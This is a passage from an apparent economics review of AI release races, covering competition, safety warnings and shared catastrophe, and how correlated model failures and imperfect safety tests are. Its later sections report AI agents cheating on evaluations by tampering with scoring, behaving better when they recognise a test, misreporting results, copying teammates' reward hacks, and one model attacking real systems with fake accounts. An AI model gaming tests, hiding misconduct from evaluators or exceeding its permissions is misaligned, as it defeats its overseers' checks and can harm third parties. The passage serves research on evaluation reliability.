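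The example also assumes that firms benefit from learning how harmful their products are. A firm earns 2.5 from a product whose harm is known but only 1 from one whose harm is unknown. This could happen if a regulator would probably ban a product of unknown risk. If the regulator would allow the product anyway and fine the firm only for proven harm, the firm would do no risk research. Figueroa and colleagues also assume that firms can't hide what they find. They expect concealment to make regulators more cautious, which could weaken or strengthen a firm's reason to investigate.

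In the release game, competition can therefore reduce β as well as the incentive to use the test. When findings are public, one firm's research helps both, but each firm can also leave part of the research to the other.

### Can a warning make a rival speed up?

A firm that publishes a finding of danger may also reveal how far it has progressed. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) studies a laboratory that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can either publish it or stay silent. A warning helps defenders prepare, for instance by repairing vulnerable software. A rival also sees the warning and must decide whether to speed up its own research.

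The warning gives the rival a reason to slow down and a reason to hurry. It confirms a danger, which makes rushing less attractive. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often than others, so the warning also suggests that the laboratory is ahead. Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up and gains more from hurrying when the laboratory is advanced. If the lead were too large to overcome, the same news would discourage the rival from hurrying.

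In the numerical example, a dangerous finding comes from an advanced laboratory 70% of the time, and the rival gains from speeding up if it thinks this probability is above 60%. If laboratories had to publish every such finding, the rival would always speed up after seeing one. When publication is voluntary, advanced laboratories stay silent more often than others because they have more to lose from a faster rival. A warning is then weaker evidence that the laboratory is advanced, so the rival speeds up only some of the time. More generally, a voluntary warning has some chance of making the rival speed up if and only if a finding chosen at random would make it do so.

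Whether the warnings reduce accidents depends on how often the rival reacts. In the example, defenders who receive a warning cut the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a rival that speeds up adds 4. Warnings therefore help as long as the rival speeds up after fewer than 75% of them. The laboratory's private reward for publishing affects this number:

| | Reward of 4 | Reward of 7 |
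|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that publish a dangerous finding | 18% | 33% |
| Other laboratories that publish one | 28% | 50% |
| Warnings after which the rival speeds up | 61% | 100% |
| Change in the overall probability of an accident, in percentage points | −0.024 | +0.077 |

The larger reward produces more warnings and more accidents. Ding proves that voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if the laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt it. Publishing has a downside for such a laboratory, so it publishes only if it expects the defenders' work to lower the risk more than the rival's reaction raises it. The reduction is no longer guaranteed if the laboratory also gains publicity or a subsidy, or if the warning protects its own users while the rival's reaction endangers others.

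That condition is hard to check. Ding's motivating case is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched with a warning that its model had found serious software vulnerabilities. Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". If a warning attracts customers or investors, the proof no longer applies, though the warning may still do more good than harm. Ding notes that one can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release dates.

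In the model, a confidential channel to defenders reduces the problem. Suppose that laboratories in the example with a reward of 4 can also report privately, for a reward of 3.75. Private reports reach fewer defenders and cut the accident probability by 2 percentage points instead of 3. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report then do so privately. The share of public warnings that make the rival speed up falls from 61% to 8%, and the reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. These results assume that private reports don't leak.

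In Choi and colleagues' release game, a rival with a similar system would learn from a failed test that its own system is probably unsafe and that its competitor won't release. In Ding's model, a dangerous finding doesn't stop the laboratory that made it from competing, so the rival still has a leader to catch. A disclosed failure is therefore more likely to slow a rival if it means the whole design is faulty than if it shows the design is powerful.

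### What if the test is already a partial release?

Real beta tests often win customers, because people who test a product may keep using it, and this can make waiting more attractive. The release game leaves this effect out. In the earlier example, two firms face a risk of 54%, perfect correlation and the 92.5% test. If running a trial while the rival releases early raises a firm's later market share from 40% to 45%, waiting earns it 0.207, compared with 0.190 from also releasing early. If the rival waits, waiting earns 0.191, compared with 0.173 from releasing alone. Both firms therefore wait, which even a perfect test could not achieve when the later share was 40%.

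But firms may then compete to run trials, in a small-scale race to the bottom. Suppose both have perfect in-house tests, and one considers a limited release to 10% of the market instead. If harm is proportional to the number of users, the trial has an expected cost of 0.008 in the first period. If it raises the firm's later share from 50% to 55% when both systems are safe, it brings in 0.023. The firm therefore runs the trial, although it would have learned at least as much from the in-house test. Its rival has the same incentive, and if both run trials, they split the market equally again and each is 0.008 worse off.

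The race depends on harm being proportional to use. If one tester could cause the full harm, the trial would have an expected cost of about 0.49, and neither firm would run it. For harms that a single user could cause, the choice of testers matters more than their number.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models that choice for AI systems that can find security vulnerabilities. A laboratory first commits to a schedule for how capable a model attackers and defenders will each have over time, and the two sides then compete. The defenders benefit from a lead in capability over the attackers, not from the level that both have reached. Giving both sides the same model at once can leave the defenders working harder just to keep up. An earlier release to the defenders gives them time to repair weaknesses before attackers can find them. The laboratory chooses the length of this head start by weighing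 the benefit to the defenders against the drawbacks of a later general release.

On this view, the order in which people get access matters more than the threshold for releasing the model. In the release game, a beta test helps only by finding unsafe systems, and an unsafe system that passes does as much harm in the second period as it would have done in the first. But if defenders use the first period to prepare, the same system does less harm later, even if the test reveals nothing. This preparation helps against misuse by attackers, but much less against a system that acts against its developer's intentions.

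Competition could also shorten the defenders' head start. If two laboratories have similar models, attackers can use whichever one reaches the general market first, so one laboratory's delay protects defenders only until the other releases its model. The laboratory that waits may also lose customers. In the example with a risk of 54% and k = 0.6, if preparation by defenders removed all liability for faults that the tests miss, each firm would earn 0.230 when both waited, the same as with a perfect test. Even then, a firm that expected its rival to release early would earn more by releasing early too.

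## Do the conclusions hold under other assumptions about harm, timing and competition?

In the two-firm game, rivals share customers but never cut prices. They choose between only two release dates, and each pays only for the harm its own system causes. The number of firms and the danger of their systems are fixed. Economists have relaxed each of these assumptions, and some conclusions about races hold up better than others.

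### Competing on price

Choi and colleagues add price competition in an appendix. When two firms are on the market in the same period, the profit on each customer falls from 1 to 1 − Δ. Consumers gain more than the firms lose, and liability stays the same.

Price competition lowers profits and so weakens every incentive to release early, but it gives the pair a strong reason to wait and each firm only a weak one. If both firms release early, they compete on price in both periods, whereas if both wait, they compete only in the second. A firm that releases alone also avoids price competition in the first period, because it has the market to itself.

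For example, take a risk of 54%, k = 0.6, L = δ = 1 and a risk correlation of 0.9. A race to the bottom is certain if the test's precision lies between these two limits:

| Profit lost to price competition | Waiting is best for the pair if the test catches more than | A firm releases alone if the test catches less than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.9% |
| 5% | 90.0% | 92.4% |

The range of tests that make a race certain grows from about half a percentage point to more than two. Choi and colleagues prove that this range grows when L = δ = 1, the loss of profit is small, and the risk and first-mover advantage are in a middle region that includes this example.

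The result doesn't hold under fierce price competition. In the same example, once competition reduces profit by more than about 11%, a firm whose rival releases early earns more by waiting than by also releasing early, so at most one firm releases early.

With a perfect test, even mild price competition makes a certain race less likely. It reduces the gain from preemptive entry to (1 − Δ)Ep but doesn't change the expected loss from being alone on the market in the first period. In the earlier example with a risk of 55%, perfect correlation and k = 0.8, both firms release early only if competition reduces profit by less than about 24%. At k = 0.7, the FOMO-driven race disappears once competition reduces profit by about 13%.

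Price competition makes insufficient entry more likely for some combinations of test precision and correlation and less likely for others. But with δ = 1 and a sufficiently harmful disaster, it is still best for society if neither firm releases early.

### Releasing at any moment

With only two possible release dates, a firm can't release slightly before its rival. Qi lets firms choose any date. As a developer works on a system, its quality rises, quickly at first and then more slowly, and the harm it does falls. As before, the first firm to release gets the larger share of the market, however late the other releases.

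Suppose that quality after t units of development is 1 − e^(−t), so that it approaches a maximum of 1, and that firms discount later profits at a rate of 0.1. A firm with no rival releases at 2.40, when further improvement is no longer worth the delay. With a rival, the first release comes much sooner. In Qi's example, harm is the square of the missing quality, so the table gives it as a percentage of what a system of zero quality would do:

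| | First release | Quality at release | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 2.40 | 91% | 0.8% |
| Leader keeps 60% | 0.72 | 51% | 24% |
| Leader keeps 80% | 0.20 | 18% | 67% |

These dates come from comparing the payoffs of leading and following. Once one firm has released, the other can no longer be first and does best to wait until 2.40. If the leader gets a 60% share, the follower earns 0.286, and so does a leader that releases at 0.72. If nobody had released by a slightly later date, leading would earn more than following, so each firm would try to release first.

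Qi states that both firms release at the early date, but this can't be an equilibrium. If both released at 0.72, they would split the market and earn 0.239 each, but either could earn 0.286 by waiting until 2.40. The model is better read as having a leader that releases at 0.72 and a follower that releases at 2.40. Each earns less than the 0.358 it would have earned if both had waited until 2.40.

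A first-mover advantage still causes a premature release when firms can choose any date, and a larger advantage still makes that release earlier. However, the firms no longer rush to release together. In Qi's model, the later firm uses the delay to build a better product. The firms also don't pay for harm, so the later firm has no liability to reduce by releasing at the same time as its rival.

How much of the problem is due to competition depends on how harmful a bad system is. If a system of zero quality does as much harm as a perfect system is worth, Qi's formula for society gives a best release date of 2.64. This is only slightly later than the date a lone firm would choose, so competition accounts for nearly all of the early release. If the harm is a hundred times larger, the best date is 4.26, and even a firm with no rival releases far too early.

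The firms in Qi's model know exactly how good and how harmful their systems are. They have nothing to learn from a test or from each other, so the model can't show whether firms would still free-ride on each other's experimentation if they could choose their release dates freely. The model also fixes a system's quality at release, whereas real developers keep improving their systems afterwards. With such improvements, the leader would give up less quality by releasing early, which would probably make the rush to release worse. Qi's finding that mandatory delays backfire relies on a similar assumption, that a system's quality is fixed once the firm announces it.

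### A disaster that ruins everyone

In the analysis so far, a firm that waits avoids liability for an early disaster. If one firm's unsafe system would also ruin its rival, waiting no longer protects the rival, which is why a larger disaster does not slow the race in Tan's model.

The first player to deploy artificial general intelligence pays a cost and wins a prize if the system is safe. Suppose that the system has a 90% chance of being safe, that deployment costs 1, that a disaster costs each player 100, and that the follower gets nothing. With a prize of 10, the two players can expect:

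- Leader: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 − 1 = −2
- Follower: −0.1 × 100 = −10

The expected harm from a disaster, 0.1 × 100, cancels out when comparing leading with following, so leading is better whenever the prize exceeds about 1.1. But the leader expects an overall gain only if the prize exceeds about 12.2. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect a loss. If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, the lower limit stays at about 1.1 and the upper one rises to about 112.

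The size of the disaster cancels out even when the winner does not take the whole prize. If the follower gets 40% of the prize, leading is better than following only when the prize is above about 5.6, however large the disaster is.

It does require that somebody will deploy anyway. Tan compares leading with following and never with an outcome in which both players hold back. The two-firm release game includes that outcome. Take the example with a risk of 55%, perfect correlation, a perfect test, k = 0.8 and δ = 1, but suppose that any unsafe release costs both firms 10 each, whoever caused it:

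| The firm's payoff, with a shared disaster | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 0.225 | −5.41 |
| Firm releases early | −4.69 | −5.05 |

If the rival releases early, releasing too raises the firm's payoff by 0.36. The disaster cancels out of this comparison, as Tan argues, so the figure would be the same for a disaster of any size. If the rival waits, releasing lowers the firm's payoff by about 4.9, mainly because of the possible disaster. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both firms wait and one in which both release.

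A larger disaster makes the race harder to justify but does not rule it out. In this example, a firm should release early only if it is more than 93% sure that its rival will. If each firm would lose 100 in the disaster, the firm must be more than 99% sure. Tan's players are in effect completely sure, because the model describes a race already under way in which each player assumes the other will accelerate.

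Tan also shows how a larger disaster could speed up the race. Suppose a player believes its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 85%. If it would lose 100 in a disaster, it expects to lose 10 if it leads and 15 if the rival does. The difference of 5 exceeds the deployment cost of 1, so the player would rather lead than follow even if the prize were worthless. If both players think this way, each rushes to keep the other's system from leading, though at least one of them is wrong about whose system is safer.

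*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The risk of a shared disaster affects their decisions, but too little. Each laboratory considers that its research might destroy its own future profits but ignores what the other two would lose, so it counts only a third of the industry's loss.

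The paper applies this to the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The racing laboratories get through it in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set their research spending to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 4% chance of catastrophe. Ending the contest for first place, while each laboratory still ignored its rivals' losses, would close more than 90% of the gap in risk. That share falls to 69% if the racing risk is 25% instead of 75%. Both shares are smaller if the laboratories start to count each other's losses before the contest ends. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap when the racing risk is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%.

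These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario. The paper sets the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories devote half of their computing power to research, and does not measure how much they gain from being first.

### Stopping when the other side can see it

In the race that Fudenberg and Koh study, where stopping is permanent, a greater shared danger does hold firms back. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and they continue to profit from what they have built. A firm whose rival has stopped keeps advancing as long as the proportional increase in profit from the next step exceeds the risk of disaster it adds.

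In one example, two firms with equally advanced technology each gain profit at a rate of 0.8 per unit of technology, with 0.3 coming from having a better product and 0.5 from taking a larger share of the market. The risk of disaster starts at a rate of 0.2 per unit and rises as the technology advances, reaching 0.8 at a level of about 3.5. The firms never pass this level if each sees immediately when the other stops.

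If the initial risk is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the limit falls from 3.5 to about 1.7. If it is 0.8, the firms stop at once. The firms therefore respond to the danger, unlike the players in Tan's model. Competition is still harmful, because in the original example a firm whose rival had stayed at the start would stop at about 1.9 instead of 3.5.

Although slow detection can lead to an endless race, Fudenberg and Koh find that more transparency does not always help. Each firm would like to be the second to stop, because it would then have the better technology. Faster detection makes it less risky to wait for the rival to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, and only much faster detection restores it.

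In a later paper by the same two economists, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can also slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety. The firms can race at top speed or "pace" by advancing only as fast as safety does.

Suppose that safety advances at half of the firms' top speed, that a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, and that its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by 0.5. The firms therefore prefer to race, even when they decide together, if the rate of disaster ahead of safety is below 0.5. If only one firm speeds up, its profit grows faster by 1. Continuous racing therefore isn't worthwhile when the rate of disaster is above 1, even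 against a rival that never slows down. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are possible outcomes.

In this middle range, the threat of a future race can keep firms from racing now. Each paces as long as the other does, and both race forever if either breaks away. The threat works only if firms notice a breakaway soon enough. With the same numbers and a discount rate of 3, the paper's formulas give these limits on how long new capabilities can stay hidden before deployment:

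| Rate of disaster when ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing cannot last |
| 0.6 | 0.25 doubling times |
| 0.9 | 1.8 doubling times |
| Above 1 | Any delay |

A doubling time here is how long a firm at top speed takes to double its profit while its rival stands still. To cooperate, firms must be almost completely open with each other when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile, but they don't need to see each other's latest work when the danger is very large.

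Tan agrees with Fudenberg and Koh that a firm can't protect itself from a shared disaster by holding back while its rival continues. They disagree about how restraint affects the rival. In Tan's model, one deployment ends the game, so the other player has no chance to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms advance in small steps and can respond to each other's restraint before it is too late.

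The more hopeful result therefore applies better to harm that builds up over several generations of AI systems than to harm that a single release could cause. If one release could cause the harm, a firm would need to know its rival's plans in advance, because the harm might already be done by the time it saw the release.

### More firms, and a choice about safety

Adding a third firm can lead to an early release when two firms would both wait. This can happen in the release game with private liability, a risk of 55%, perfect correlation, a perfect test and L = δ = 1. If the first firm to release keeps 60% of the market, its gain from going first, Ep, is 0.045. That is less than half of the expected first-period loss of 0.10, so two firms both wait. With three firms, each gets only a third of the market if all wait, instead of half. If a lone early firm would still keep 60%, its gain from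 going first rises to 0.12, which exceeds the expected loss, so at least one firm releases early.

But an early firm might keep a smaller share of the market when it has more rivals. With two firms, a 60% share is 1.2 times an equal share. If that ratio stays at 1.2, the first of three firms keeps 40%, its gain is only 0.03, and all three can wait. Qi argues that each additional developer makes preemption more attractive. In the release game, this is true only if the first firm's share doesn't fall too far as rivals enter.

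The danger of a system may also depend on competition, though in the release game the prior risk is the same however many firms compete. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down.

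One analysis finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves spending from safety to speed. The industry as a whole becomes faster, and the technology is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. This is a stronger reason to worry about competition than the release game provides, because in that game rivals affect only when firms release their systems, not how well they build them.

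When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them race even though the expected value of reaching the goal is negative. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that firms will suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This is similar to Tan's argument, except that here it applies only when there are enough firms.

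When each firm has more resources, the technology always arrives sooner, but whether the risk rises or falls depends on the same critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make the technology safer when there are few firms, because each can spend more on both safety and speed. Above the critical number, extra resources increase the risk, plausibly because a firm has little reason to spend on safety when it expects even its own success to have negative value.

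*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a similar warning about increasing the number of laboratories, with a qualification. If the industry's total danger at a given level of research doesn't depend on how many laboratories there are, adding laboratories gives each one a stronger incentive to hurry. If every new laboratory adds its own danger, each may do less research, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates.

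Economic models differ on how much one cautious firm can slow its rivals. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when one firm credibly commits to safety, its rivals slow down too, and everyone may be better off. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals slow down only partly, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. In the earlier example of the two-firm release game, one firm's credible promise to wait leads its rival to wait too at k = 0.7, but doesn't change the rival's decision at k = 0.8.

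## How correlated are the risks, how much does being first pay, and how much do tests reveal?

The release game's predictions for real companies depend on the risk correlation ρ, the early firm's share k and the test precision β. No study measures these directly, but researchers have measured related quantities, such as how often different AI models give the same wrong answer. Some of these are closer than others to what the game's parameters represent.

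### Do rival systems fail together?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both had got wrong and counted how often the two had picked the same wrong answer:

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
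|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 on Helm. Accuracy made a larger difference on Helm. For two models from different companies, both one standard deviation more accurate than average (ahead of roughly five models in six), the paper's regression predicts agreement of about 74%. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Goel and others that also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The leading companies' systems, which matter most in a release race, may therefore be more alike than the averages suggest.

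Agreement on wrong answers differs from ρ, which measures whether two systems fail together. Suppose two models each get 20 questions out of 100 wrong. If their errors are independent, they both miss about 4 of the same questions. If they pick the same wrong answer each time, their agreement is 100%, although the correlation between their failures is zero. If they miss the same 20 questions but always pick different wrong answers, their agreement is zero and the correlation is 1.

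The agreement figures may also overstate how alike the models are. Some wrong answers are so plausible that even very different models would choose them. And if the answer key has a mistake in it, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error, which would happen more often with accurate models.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) comes closer to measuring ρ because it counts joint failures. All 37 models it tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. If the models had failed independently, each would have needed to get about 89% of the questions wrong to produce that many joint failures, which is hardly better than guessing among ten answers. Real models do far better than that, so their errors must have fallen on the same questions. This may only mean that some questions are hard, but the cause of joint failures doesn't matter in the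 release game. A fault that is hard for any developer to avoid correlates their risks just as shared technology does.

Cheating is more relevant to dangerous behaviour than exam questions, which are a poor guide to it. An agent (an AI model that carries out a task by itself) cheats when it gets its work accepted by breaking the rules of the task, such as by looking up the answer or tampering with the scoring program. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked for cheating in its security tests, where models have to find hidden data in a simulated network. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat. The five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, did so in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that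 21 of 22 models cheated on security tasks.

Deliberate attacks show a similar pattern. Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI security, ran a public competition with AISI in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every system from the leading companies failed at least once, according to The Decoder.

These results are evidence of a high prior risk, λ, rather than a high ρ, because every system has the fault. If all systems are certain to fail, a firm learns nothing about its own system from a rival's failure. A high ρ requires that some systems are safe and some are not, and that a firm can learn something about its own system from what happens to its rival's.

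Systems do differ a great deal in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the company launched in December 2026, includes a test of 20 models in 25 scenarios. These are some of the results, with those missing from the tracker's front page supplied by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

| System | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
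|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Differences this large limit how correlated two systems' failures can be. In 1,000 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in 8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 628. Even if Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in all 8 of the runs where GPT-6.2 Astra did, the correlation between the two systems' cheating would be only 0.07. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, it could be as high as 0.70. Two systems can reach a correlation of 1 only if they fail equally often. Choi and colleagues ensure this by giving both firms the same prior risk.

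The company that made a system is a poor predictor of its rate. Google's models range from 8% to almost 63%, so two systems from one firm can differ more than two from competitors. The rates are also uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same average as Fable 5.2. The ranking of systems also depends on the hazard. Google's newest models were among the strongest in a test of whether agents obey instructions an outsider hid in the material they read.

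Safeguards against misuse vary just as widely. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get four companies' models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. Anthropic would have learned little about its own safeguards by watching xAI's fail.

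These averages don't show whether different companies' agents cheat in the same situations, which would be a much better proxy for ρ. Gray Swan publishes results by environment as well as by model, so someone could work this out.

Systems may also start to fail together after release. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 agents, running on six AI models, could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If agents from different companies work together, one company's fault could spread to another's system. The release game does not model this spread, because ρ is fixed before either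 firm releases, and a firm that tests its system in isolation would not detect it.

So ρ is probably above zero for faults that come from common training methods, and it may be close to zero for safeguards that each company builds itself. These rough estimates are precise enough for some of the game's results. With a heavy liability, for example, a correlation of 0.024 could be enough for a firm to drop its system after seeing its rival's fail. But the stalemates in which both firms wait for each other required a correlation above 0.75 in the example with a risk of 60%, and the evidence on cheating gives little reason to expect one that high between systems as different as those in the table.

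### What does a head start bring?

A company's market share is a poor measure of k, because the leader may have the best product, and k is defined on the assumption that both firms' systems are equally good. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect k to be above one half, but don't estimate it.

The size of k depends on how many customers are still open to persuasion when the rival arrives. Suppose that the early firm has served the whole market until then. A fraction s of its customers now reconsider, and a fraction g of all customers in the second period are new. If the new customers and those who reconsider split evenly between the two firms, and everyone else stays, the early firm's share is:

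k = ½ + ½(1 − g)(1 − s)

If half of the old customers reconsider and there are no new ones, k is 0.75. If the market has also doubled, so that half of the customers are new, k is 0.625. Customers who divide their spending evenly between the two firms have the same effect on k as customers who reconsider.

Market growth doesn't change firms' incentive to race. The gain from preemptive entry, Ep, is proportional to δ(k − ½). When the market doubles, the value of the second period, δ, doubles and k − ½ halves, so the product stays at 0.25 (1 × 0.25 without growth, 2 × 0.125 with it). With a 45% chance that both systems are safe, Ep is about 0.11 either way. That exceeds the expected first-period loss of 0.10 in the earlier example, so both firms release early. A leader's falling share of a fast-growing market is therefore weak evidence that being first doesn't pay, because the advantage depends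 on how many of its first customers the leader keeps.

Switching costs affect s. An AI agent that has learned a customer's preferences and habits is hard to replace because a new one would have to learn them again. A company that has built its software around one provider may also have to change other programs if it switches. Choi and colleagues expect these costs to grow as people rely more on personalised agents. Someone who only asks a chatbot occasional questions loses much less by switching, so s could be near 1 for such users.

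The formula assumes that new customers have no preference between the firms, but data feedback could lead them to favour the early one. Users' requests and corrections help a firm improve its system, which attracts more users. Choi and colleagues cite British and Portuguese competition authorities on this point. The Portuguese authority emphasises unusual requests, which are hard for developers to anticipate, so they learn about them mainly from users.

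Hagiu and Wright (2025), whom Choi and colleagues cite as sceptics, argue that the loop is weaker when other firms can get similar data, or when a system soon learns most of what it can from its users. In an invented example of the second condition, each period of use removes half of a system's remaining faults. A firm that starts one period early has removed 50% when its rival has removed none, 75% when its rival has removed 50%, and 87.5% when its rival has removed 75%. The early firm stays ahead, but the gap halves every period. Because k in the two-period game represents the average over the whole future, a lead that fades like this gives a k closer to one half than the first months would suggest.

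According to Choi and colleagues, Korinek and Vipra (2025) describe another feedback loop. AI models now do much of the programming and other mental work of building new models, so a laboratory with better models than its competitors can develop the next ones faster and might pull further and further ahead.

Recent evidence supports the first half of this argument. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought AI was probably making Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. One of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

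But a firm's lead depends on its speed relative to its rivals, which also use AI. If AI makes one laboratory 2 times as fast and its competitor 1.8 times as fast, in a year the first gains 0.2 years of unaided research on the second, which the second could make up in about six weeks.

The loop also depends less on release dates than the others do. A laboratory can use a new model for its own research without selling it, so the benefit goes to the first firm to build a good model, even if another firm releases one first. A firm that spends the first period on beta testing keeps this advantage. Early release helps only indirectly, by bringing in revenue that can pay for more computing power.

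A firm can also lose its research lead if information leaks. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers," so it evidently believes that rivals could use what it knows to catch up.

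Choi and colleagues also count the rising cost of the most advanced systems as a source of first-mover advantage, because a market of a given size can then support fewer firms. This argument is less convincing, because high costs favour firms with a lot of money, which need not be the first to release.

### What do tests miss?

A safety test consists of many trials, and its precision depends on how often the fault appears. If a fault appears in a fraction p of trials, the probability that n independent trials reveal it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 1,000 trials. After release, a million uses would produce it about 100 times. For such rare faults, β is low and actual use is much more informative than testing, as in Gans's model of learning by doing.

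A system that behaves better under test lowers β further. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put two versions of one Anthropic model in an environment that tempts agents to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour:

| | Without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|
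| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If 34% is how often Fable 5.2 would really cheat on such a task, ten trials would expose it 98% of the time. If the model recognises the test and cheats in only 7% of trials, ten trials would expose it 52% of the time. Fifty trials would raise that to 97%, so more testing can make up for some of the loss, unless the model never cheats when it recognises a test. peralice calls the results very tentative. They come from a couple of days' work, and the comparison covers only one environment. The 34% could also be too low, since the model may have recognised the test without the extra line.

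Reviewers can also misread what they find. On peralice's wider set of tests, the grading program marked some of Fable 5.2's work as cheating. The model had misreported the numbers in its code, but its own account looked honest, so peralice at first thought the grader was at fault. Over the whole set, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%, although both score 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. A firm could therefore reach different conclusions about which system is safer depending on the test it chose.

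AISI and Anthropic found that newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5, a model that had attacked real systems during a test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. In the release game, better training would mean a lower prior risk, λ, while awareness would mean a lower test precision, β. Either could produce the same test results, but only better training would make release safer.

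Estimates of how often models cheat depend heavily on how carefully auditors look. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions and had each of the 1,518 records audited individually. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of runs but only 26.1% without cheating, so they passed by cheating in about 15% of runs. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST, which Kouremetis cites, found cheating in 0.3% of records from a set of security tasks called Cybench. Some of this difference must come from the different models and tasks, but NIST also warned that its review tool might have missed cases.

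Undetected cheating on a test makes a system look more capable than it is, which could lead a firm to be too cautious about dangerous abilities. It also makes the system look better behaved than it is, and this is the error that lowers β.

Asking the system doesn't solve the problem, because AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often didn't mention it in the reasoning they wrote while working. AISI had more success using a second AI model to read the full record of each run, but it still treats the resulting figures as lower bounds.

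AI reviewers are less reliable when the systems they judge make similar mistakes to their own. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was often stronger for models from the grader's own company. A firm that checks a new system with an older one from the same family may therefore have a lower β than it thinks.

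Common blind spots also reduce what firms can gain by sharing results. In the earlier example, with perfectly correlated systems and tests that catch 75% of unsafe systems, two firms that pooled their results missed 6% of unsafe pairs because their tests erred independently. If both firms use the same tests and these always miss the same faults, pooling adds nothing and 25% of unsafe pairs pass.

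### How much confidence do the results justify?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, was low. The report lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes.

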